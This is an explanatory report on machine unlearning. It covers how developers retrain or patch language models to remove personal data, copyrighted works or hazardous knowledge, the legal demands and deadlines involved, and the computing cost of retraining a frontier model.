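# Retraining or patching AI models: the cost of removing data and knowledge as demands accumulate

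## What removal from a trained model means

Removing material from a trained AI model means changing or replacing the model so that it no longer holds, or at least no longer shows, what it learned from that material. The material may be one person's private details, a publisher's books, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A removal demand is any request, finding or order that calls for such removal, and some are legally binding.

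Researchers call the technical side of removal "machine unlearning". The field developed around the European Union's data protection law of 2016, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), early work aimed to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the erased data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found 810 papers about it on a large preprint server by December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

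### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the program. At each token, the program compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Grammar, facts and some whole passages end up in the weights this way because they all help with prediction.

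The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the whole training process for one family of models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 375 billion weights. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then continued with the same prediction task on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. During about 13 more days of post-training, the team had the model attempt tasks such as searching and using tools, rewarded the successful attempts, and finally trained it on worked demonstrations. Developers generally also use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Pretraining uses most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a developer who redoes pretraining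 has to redo everything after it.

The finished weights fill 758 gigabytes. The training data that the team released fills 21.6 terabytes, nearly thirty times as much, and no part of the weights file corresponds to any one document. Write *w* for the weights and *x* for a batch of text. A simple training step is then

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · *g*(*w*(old), *x*)

where *g* is the direction in which the prediction error on *x* grows fastest and η is a small step size. It would be convenient if a developer could look up the step that a certain web page caused and subtract it. But every later step started from weights that the page had already moved, and would have gone somewhere slightly different without it. After a few trillion tokens the effect of the page has mixed with the effects of everything else.

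Deleting the page from the stored dataset therefore affects only future training runs. The existing model's weights are stored in a separate file and don't change. To address the material in that model, a developer can either retrain or patch it. Retraining means training the model again without the material, either from scratch or from a saved point. Patching means changing the trained model, or the system around it, so that it no longer outputs the material.

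### Forty pages and four standards

A developer's crawl might collect 40 web pages containing the same person's home address, including an old club newsletter, a planning notice, a people-search site and the many sites that copied it. Whether the trained model can produce the address depends on much more than the number of copies. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted invented biographies into training data, each a set number of times between zero and 256, and then tested whether the personal details could be extracted. In a model of 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for almost complete success if the attacker already had most of the person's other details. Success was much lower when the attacker had only a name. Varying the wording between pages gives little protection, since the details could also be extracted from models trained on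 paraphrased biographies.

In these experiments, the effect was weaker with more training text and stronger in larger models. The biggest current models are larger and trained on more text, so the results do not show what 40 copies among 15 trillion tokens would do, but the person still has enough reason to ask for removal.

The developer then needs a test for whether the address has been removed, called the removal standard. The strictest standard is exact removal, which requires the resulting model to be one that training without the 40 pages would have produced. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this formally in *Position*. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set (here the 40 pages) and *R* the retain set, which is the rest of *D*. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the text, so training on *R* could produce many slightly different models, each with some probability.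 Removal is exact when the developer's procedure produces each of these models with the same probability as training on *R* would.

Exact removal means deleting the pages and training again. Training can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, only if it was saved before the first of the 40 pages was used. If the pages are spread randomly through the training run, the first appears on average about 1/41 of the way in, so a checkpoint rarely saves much training. Exact removal is attractive because "the algorithm is the proof," as Liu (2024) writes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, so nobody has to test whether the pages still influence the weights.

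Approximate unlearning relaxes "the same probabilities" to "close enough". The developer edits the existing weights, and the result passes if it lies within some tolerance of what retraining would have given. One common measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, a branch of mathematics that limits how much any single record can affect a result. For every set *S* of possible models it requires

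Pr[edited model in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ

and the same again with the two models swapped. With ε and δ both at zero this is exact removal. For the address, a developer might run the training step in reverse on the 40 pages, which makes the address less probable, while training normally on other text to limit the damage.

Measuring how far an edited model is from a retrained one requires training the second model, which editing was meant to avoid. Many researchers therefore use an easier test and check whether the model still gives the address when asked. A model that refuses every question about the person passes this test, even though a model trained without the pages might well give a wrong street in the right town. Yoon and colleagues object to this practice and would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model.

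Output suppression leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer either filters the address out of each answer before the user sees it or gives the model a standing instruction not to reveal it. The developer usually has to keep the address on file to recognise it, even though the person asked to be forgotten. Liu adds that for an obscure person, an instruction that spells out the address may itself leak into the answers. Filters also work only where somebody runs them, and anyone who downloads the weights of an open model gets the model without the filter.

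The loosest form of removal is exclusion from the next model. The developer deletes the 40 pages from its stored data, marks them so that later crawls skip them, and keeps offering the current model unchanged. Liu describes how a company such as OpenAI could collect requests over a year and satisfy them together when it next trains a base model. Until then, the address remains in the model people are using. Once the new model has replaced the old one, the removal may be very close to exact, provided the address does not return to the training data another way, such as through synthetic text. A model that has memorised an address can reproduce it in text that a developer later trains on, and about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* were machine-generated.

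### Removing and suppressing

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns which data influenced the weights, from suppression, which concerns what the system outputs. Most of the edits that researchers make to a language model's weights only make certain outputs less likely, so Bogen and colleagues class them as suppression, together with filters, even though editing the weights sounds like removal. Not everyone classifies the methods the same way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods, counts the reversed training step as typical of methods that intend removal, while Yoon and colleagues list it under suppression. A company that tells someone "we have removed your data" could mean any of these things.

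Suppressing an address by filtering a model's output does not guarantee removal, since the address may remain in the weights. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting information from the source data does not guarantee suppression either, because the model can regenerate it. For example, a model that has learned from many other phone numbers, and from numbers in general, may still produce a deleted phone number.

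Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often models complete text that has been deleted from their training data. They trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word from the first half. Then they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed as many as 40% of them. With the strictest filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the models still completed about 1%. The team searched the training data for a few randomly chosen passages that the models still completed and found near-duplicates of every one. The passages completed despite the strictest filter tended to follow a pattern, such as counting in Roman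 numerals.

This is only partly reassuring for the address. A street and house number can't be inferred from a pattern, and the team found no sign that models of up to 2.8 billion weights produced passages from nothing. The more likely failure is that the developer's search missed a forty-first page, where the address is abbreviated or misspelt. The person who made the request would surely count that as a failure of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would not, provided the page was outside the forget set, because a model retrained on the remaining data would know the address too.

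Information that a model infers is harder to remove. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who enters a few facts about someone and gets back a revealing statement about that person's health, which the model infers from what it learned about similar people. Deleting the person's own pages would not prevent that inference.

### Records, works and capabilities

The address is the easy kind of target because it concerns one definite person, and a developer can in principle list every document that contains it. But training data is not sorted by person, and someone has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a request covering photographs includes a family picture or one where the person is only in the background.

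Material drawn from a particular work is harder to identify in full. A developer can search for copies of a novel but could not find every quotation, review and summary of it, and a newspaper could never list every retelling of its articles. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs with Mickey in them. A developer could also remove too much. US copyright protects the expression in a book but not its facts and ideas, so erasing everything a model can say about the book would go further than the author's claim.

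When the target is a capability, such as knowledge useful for weapons, there is no list of documents to remove. Bogen and colleagues observe that formulas for toxic molecules follow from a high-school chemistry curriculum. Hardly anyone would want a model without high-school chemistry. Models can also learn abilities from small amounts of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early language model that Radford and others trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in them.

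A developer who wants to retrain without a capability therefore has to define the forget set. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then dropped every pretraining document that contained two or more of the terms, 8.42% of the total. They tried two filters on the final stretch of training data. The word list alone dropped 9.36% of documents, and adding a classifier that could let harmless ones back in lowered this to 4.96%. Both versions count as retraining without the dangerous biology, and the data doesn't determine which is right. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, varied their classifier's threshold, which removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens.

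Exact removal still has a meaning here, but only relative to a forget set that somebody chose. Yoon and colleagues call such goals policy-defined, meaning that a person has to decide what the model should be unable to do, and success then depends on how the model performs on a test. Removal also covers only what the model learned in training. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked the biology knowledge but could use it when the prompt supplied it.

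Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that a rival's model produced. The set of documents is definite, but the model may have learned a general skill at mathematics from them. Yoon and colleagues argue that exact removal would then have to take away whatever part of that skill came from the solutions, and that a model that merely fails to repeat them has not met the standard.

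The strictest standard is also the most expensive because it requires training the model again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. That is fair if every demand triggers a new run, but developers train new base models anyway, and leaving 40 pages out of a planned run adds little cost beyond that of finding them. The cost of meeting the strictest standard therefore depends on how long everyone is willing to wait. The developer does not bear the harm caused by waiting. The person whose address is in the data stays exposed for months, and a delay in removing a dangerous capability puts people at risk who never heard of the demand.

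## Who demands removal, and how quickly it must happen

How long a developer has to remove something depends on who demands it. Individuals send deletion requests under privacy laws, which usually give a company one to three months to answer. Courts and regulators issue orders that can cover anything from six songs to every model a company built with tainted data. When testers, often the developer's own staff, find hazardous knowledge in a model, the deadline is usually the planned release date.

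### Deletion requests

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the 2016 law that prompted much of the research on machine unlearning. Article 17 lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. Developers who collect text from the web generally rely on their "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. A person who wants their data removed then has to object, and the developer must erase it unless it has compelling reasons to keep it. Someone whose home address appears on 40 web pages would probably succeed, but a minister who wants a scandal removed from a model probably wouldn't, because Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of expression and information.

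Under Article 12(3) of the GDPR, the organisation must tell the person what it has done within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it explains the delay within the first month. Strictly, this limit applies to the reply, so a developer who writes back after three weeks to say that it will leave the person's address out of its next base model has met it, but has not necessarily erased anything "without undue delay". A company that ignores people's rights under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

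Neither article mentions trained models. The duty covers personal data, so the developer has to change the weights only if they contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they do.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models hold no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships among them, none of which refers to a particular person. The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that attacks requiring disproportionate effort turn the weights into personal data. On this view, a person can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model, so a filter that reliably blocks the person's data would fully satisfy the demand. The commissioner added that even unlawful training would not make later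 use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It said authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. In the Board's view, a model qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model and very unlikely that an ordinary query would reveal it. Authorities should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

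The Board's argument, which concerns what people can get out of a model, is stronger than Hamburg's, which concerns how the model stores information. Compressing a customer list makes the names in it illegible, but the list is still subject to data protection law. The Board's test is also hard to pass, given that Wei and colleagues could extract invented biographies after as few as 16 copies. The Board said that if a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

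Most requests concern one person and a model that nobody has declared unlawful. The most practical advice on these comes from the 2025 recommendations of the CNIL, the French authority. A developer that still has its training data can satisfy a request by retraining, and may retrain periodically so that one run covers many requests. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters on the model's output if the developer can show that they work. It prefers general rules that stop a system from revealing personal data over a blacklist of the people who complained. French guidance therefore accepts three of the four removal standards (exact removal, exclusion from the next model and output suppression), depending on cost. However, new base models don't appear every three months, so a developer that plans to retrain periodically still needs another measure in the meantime.

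After blocking ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI less than three weeks, until 30 April, to meet a list of conditions. One condition required OpenAI to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and told the authority that it could not yet correct errors.

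Article 19 requires an organisation that erases data to inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that publishes its model's weights can announce a corrected version, but it has no list of the people who downloaded the old one and cannot make them switch.

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A business has 45 days to act on a deletion request and can extend this to 90. The amendment is of limited use to the person with the 40 web pages, because the right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the law largely exempts publicly available information. It is much more useful to a user whose chatbot conversation the developer used for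 training. A developer could also argue from the phrase "capable of outputting" that a system with a good enough filter no longer holds the information in the legal sense.

No developer appears to publish a count of the removal requests it receives about its trained models. California requires businesses that handle the data of 10 million or more residents to publish how many deletion requests they receive each year. But these businesses don't have to list requests about trained models separately from requests to delete an account or a chat history, which are much easier to carry out.

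The nearest public figures on removal requests come from search engines. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask Google to stop showing certain pages in searches for their name. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) covers the 3.2 million web addresses that people asked Google to delist in the first five years. That averages about 53,000 addresses a month, and the GDPR allows one month for a first reply. 1,000 requesters, some of them presumably law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16% of the requests.

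Search delisting is only an analogy for removal from a model. Models may attract fewer requests, because anyone can search for their own name and find a page they dislike, while few people know what a language model could reveal about them. Delisting also takes Google little work beyond the decision, since it hides only one link. If a developer received even a hundredth of Google's volume, it would have about 530 items a month.

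### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 2019 it has sometimes ordered model deletion, which requires a company to destroy a trained model as well as the data behind it. The first case was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data on about a quarter of a million users and tens of millions of their friends. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that came from it "in whole or in part". The firm had already collapsed, so the case did not show how model deletion would work in practice.

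The next case, in 2021, involved Everalbum, a photo storage company that had built facial recognition by combining millions of faces from its users' photographs with public datasets. It had not obtained proper consent, and it had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The Commission gave it 90 days to destroy the models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Similar orders followed in 2023 against the doorbell-camera company Ring, over models derived from customers' videos, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops.

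None of these companies had to give up a large language model. Their systems were specialised, and a company could replace one or carry on without it. But the wording of the orders would also cover much larger models. It requires the deletion of any model developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data, so read literally, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to be deleted if 40 pages of its training data were unlawful. Whether such an order would be proportionate is a separate dispute.

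A developer ordered to delete a model cannot patch it instead. The company has to destroy the weights and train any replacement without the data, which amounts to exact removal with a period in between when there is no model. The 90 days in Everalbum's case began only when the Commission issued the order, well over a year after the conduct it described. An investigation gives a company time to prepare a replacement, but it also means that everyone else waits a long time for the deletion.

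### Songs inside the model

Copyright owners have sued over particular works, and judges have had to decide whether a trained model contains copies of them. The leading cases come from Munich, where GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, has won twice.

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court found unauthorised copies of the lyrics both in the memory of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and in the chatbot's answers. Storing the words as probability values still counted as copying, because European copyright law covers reproduction "in any form". GEMA, the plaintiff, gave the chatbot simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the originals. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory,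 this comparison was enough to convince the court, so GEMA did not have to find the lyrics in the weights.

OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, unless rights holders opt out. The court accepted that the exception can cover AI training, as Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) emphasises, but only if the training doesn't lead to memorisation. The lawsuit covered only those two models, so the court did not consider whether later models also held the lyrics. OpenAI's current model was already version 5.1 when Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* described the ruling. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

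The second case concerned Suno, an American company whose system turns a short text prompt into a finished song. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited the company from copying the works for training in the United States, holding memorised copies in a model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and producing recognisable versions of the songs. It also ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and held it liable for damages.

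Memorisation was harder to prove for music. Suno had rounded off its audio data before training, so the finished model did not contain the recordings, and GEMA had to show that the model contained the compositions. GEMA's prompts gave the lyrics, a style and the title but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and it ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court reasoned that a familiar tune in the output could only have come from the model, since the same words fit countless melodies.

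Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data and that GEMA had provoked the results with 338 prompts. The court observed that GEMA had claimed only six songs, and that popular songs are repeated most often in a training set. It accepted one matching output per song as enough, and did not consider it steering to enter the same neutral prompt many times, because repetition changes neither the model nor the probabilities.

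The Suno ruling also set a lower threshold for what counts as a copy. In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as taken over completely. In the Suno case, it held that a model has memorised a work if the weights hold at least part of its content, beyond the general patterns a model learns from music. The judges compared this with an MP3 file, which discards whatever people can't hear and is still a copy. Editing a model until it no longer reproduces a song note for note may therefore not be enough if an ordinary listener would still recognise the song.

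Checking such an edit requires many outputs. If a model produces a recognisable version of a song once in 176 attempts on average, a developer who listens to 100 outputs has a 57% chance of missing it, since (175/176)^100 is about 0.57. To be 95% sure of hearing it at least once, the developer would need about 526 outputs for that one prompt, and users will think of other prompts.

The four prohibitions need different remedies. Suno could use an output filter to block recognisable songs. A filter might also help with the ban on offering the model, because the court's finding there depended on the model producing the songs in response to open-ended prompts. It would not remove the copies in the weights. Removing them would require editing the model or retraining it without the compositions, and the training ban requires Suno to leave the six works out of future training runs anyway. Moving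 the weights to servers outside Germany might also satisfy the ban on holding copies there, without removing anything from the model.

The court also remarked in its judgment that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the data mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. A developer would then need a licence, or an argument under some other rule, for every protected work it trains on.

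German law gives no standard grace period for such an injunction. It normally binds once the claimant can enforce it, and a court can then fine the defendant up to €250,000 for each breach. Suno can appeal, however. The injunction targeted versions 3.5 and 4 of its model, and Conventus Law notes that the court left later versions to the enforcement stage. A company that releases models often enough may have replaced the disputed one before anybody enforces the judgment, but the replacement helps the songwriters only if it has not memorised the same songs.

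### A different answer in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the photograph agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. Mrs Justice Smith accepted that intangible things such as software can be infringing copies. But she held, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one.

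This partly contradicts the Munich ruling, but MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns against treating the decisions as opposites, because the courts had different evidence before them. GEMA showed the judges songs that the models had produced. Getty, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explain, never argued that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its photographs. It argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* adds that the two countries define reproduction differently. An English court might still rule differently from Mrs Justice Smith if it saw a model reproduce a photograph as readily as GPT-4 reproduced "Atemlos".

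In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability liable after all, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, Stability might have to remove very little. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that Stability brings the weights into Britain only when someone there downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably remain lawful. Stability could withdraw the download and still let British users use the same weights online.

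### The first European case on chatbots

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not. A Hungarian publisher of news websites, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training, on how to apply the law on press publishers' rights. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

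Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). No evidence showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in any case he did not consider training an "online use" of them, the kind of use the publishers' right covers. He added for completeness that the data mining exception generally allows training on protected works. He described some of his views on these hypothetical matters as provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

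The rest of his opinion concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a question. In his view, publishers have no monopoly on the news itself, but Google may infringe their rights if it gets around a paywall or another effective barrier, or if the answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

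Removing the articles from Gemini's weights would not help Like Company much, because the system can fetch them again. The measures Szpunar has in mind must act on what the system retrieves and shows the user, so his test is closest to output suppression. The publisher's example probably fails this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise it, Gemini gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

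The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. If they follow it, they will leave the Munich court's view of memorised works to the German appeal courts, at least for now.

Few court orders exist so far, and each names only a few works. Far more claims are possible. GEMA alone represents about 100,000 members, and Anthropic's 2025 Bartz settlement with book authors covered roughly 480,000 books. Each claimant must show that a particular model memorised a particular work, which slows claims for now, but a collecting society that can automate its prompts could show this for many songs.

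### Findings of hazardous knowledge

A finding that a model has hazardous knowledge usually begins with its score on a test of subjects such as virology, chemical synthesis or breaking into computer systems. The *WMDP Benchmark* of 2024 contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measure dangerous knowledge indirectly. Other tests are closer to practical work, such as the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which covers problems that arise in a laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 44%. Developers also run trials to see whether people without training get further with the model than without it.

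The developer then compares the results with a threshold that it has usually set itself. Unlike a court's ruling, the results don't identify specific documents or works, so the developer must also decide which knowledge to remove and how far the score should fall.

A case from 2025 shows why the release date usually serves as the deadline. In May, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could no longer rule out that the model would give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy required stronger protection in that situation, so Anthropic released the model with the protection already in place, including classifiers that watch for dangerous exchanges and block them. By removal standards this was output suppression, since the knowledge stayed in the weights.

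OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a model that summer. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material from the pretraining data. It also trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, to see what a determined user could achieve with the download, and judged that this copy remained below its threshold for high risk. It published the weights on 5 August.

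The developer in both cases chose the date and could have moved it, so the deadline is softer than the GDPR's one month. It is harder in another way, because each week of delay loses sales and lets competitors get ahead. Testers may have only a short time between when a model is ready to test and its planned launch. Retraining a large model takes far longer, so a problem found at this stage pushes the developer towards patching the model, delaying the launch or restricting the release. A developer who wants to keep the knowledge out of the weights has to decide before pretraining starts, when it has no model to test.

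Other findings come after release, when outside researchers, government institutes or ordinary users discover prompts that get around a model's refusals, or when the developer notices that someone has misused the model. The dangerous answers are already available by then, so removal should happen as soon as possible. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. If the weights have been published, a corrected version protects only the people who choose to install it.

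Public law offers little further guidance on timing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither provision specifies how many days a developer has to remove knowledge.

Nobody keeps a public register of these findings. There are probably few at any one time compared with deletion requests, since a single finding can cover a whole field such as virology. But the findings recur with new models. Leaving a song out of the training data mostly deals with that song, whereas a more capable model may infer what an earlier one had to learn from its data, so testers have to start again with each new model.

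| Stream | Target | Deadline | Standard that the text seems to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion request under the GDPR | Personal data about one person | Erasure without undue delay; a reply within one month, or three for complex or numerous requests | Disputed. The European Data Protection Board's view can reach the weights; the CNIL accepts filters where retraining is disproportionate; Hamburg's view reaches only inputs and outputs |
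| Deletion request in California | Personal information collected from the consumer | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | Unclear; output suppression may be enough |
| FTC model deletion order | Every model built even partly with the unlawful data | Set in each order; 90 days for Everalbum's models | Destruction of the model, with exact removal for any replacement |
| Munich copyright injunction | Named songs or lyrics, in the weights and in the outputs | As soon as the claimant can enforce it | No recognisable part of the work left in the weights; approximate unlearning might pass, but a filter alone would not |
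| Finding of hazardous knowledge | A capability, with no fixed list of documents | Usually the release date; after release, as soon as possible | A low enough risk in tests; developers accept output suppression for models they host, while published weights need protection that survives further training |

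## What retraining a frontier model costs in money and time

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Retraining the largest one with a public cost estimate would take roughly $500 million to $800 million of computing and use 200,000 chips for seven to twelve weeks. The newest models probably cost more, but their developers don't publish their costs. The cost hardly depends on how much data the developer removes, because nearly all the computing goes into training on the remaining data.

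### From tokens to dollars

Researchers measure the computing in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the usual rule for language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. To predict a token, the program multiplies a number by each weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are active for each token, and only those weights count.

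By this rule, Wei and colleagues took about 4.8×10^21 FLOP to train their model of 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. A frontier run takes around 100,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and a year later still described it as the largest known run. Training a model with 2 trillion active weights on 42 trillion tokens would take the same amount of computing.

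To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

Most estimates use the Nvidia H100 chip as their unit, and its peak speed is 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 3600 converts seconds into hours.

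At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.25×10^18 FLOP an hour, so a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would need about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $800 million, and a cluster of 200,000 chips would finish it in 84 days. At the same rates, the model that Wei and colleagues trained would cost less than $8,000, which is why academics can retrain small models repeatedly to study removal.

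If the developer repeats the main training run without the 40 web pages that contain someone's home address, the run will cost 76 cents less, assuming each page has about 1,000 of the 42 trillion tokens. Filtering out a whole subject that makes up 8% of the tokens would save about $64 million if the developer didn't replace them with other text.

Utilisation and chip prices are both uncertain, and they change the result a lot:

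| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 | Time on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion | 195 days |
| 35% | 401 million | $600 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion | 84 days |
| 50% | 281 million | $420 million | $560 million | $840 million | 59 days |

Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining because they studied Chinese companies and based their estimates on the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and connections. The first row is therefore pessimistic for an American developer.

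Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 itself took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, well below the worked example. Those hours imply a utilisation of 57%, above the usual range. xAI may have done part of the training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. With the higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for such training, utilisation would be a normal 37%. Alternatively, one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch bases them largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

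### Larger runs since Grok 4

Grok 4 is now more than a year old, and training costs for frontier language models are growing 3.5-fold a year, while the computing used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The two rates are consistent, because each year a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4.

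If costs have followed this trend since Grok 4, a run at the end of 2026 would use about 5×10^27 FLOP and cost about $2.9 billion. This estimate extrapolates from one model, which may well have been above the trend because it was the largest of its day. Published records do not yet include a run at this price. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, when the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

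Older projections were fairly close. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and they expected runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Their estimates based on cloud rental prices averaged about twice those based on hardware wear and electricity, so a developer that owns its chips may pay much less than the formula suggests. For Grok 4, however, Epoch got $490 million with both methods.

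Some models in use cost less to train. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a statement from Anthropic that Sonnet 3.7 had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and that much bigger models would follow. An order to retrain a mid-sized model like that would inconvenience a large developer but hardly threaten it.

### Research that nobody has to repeat

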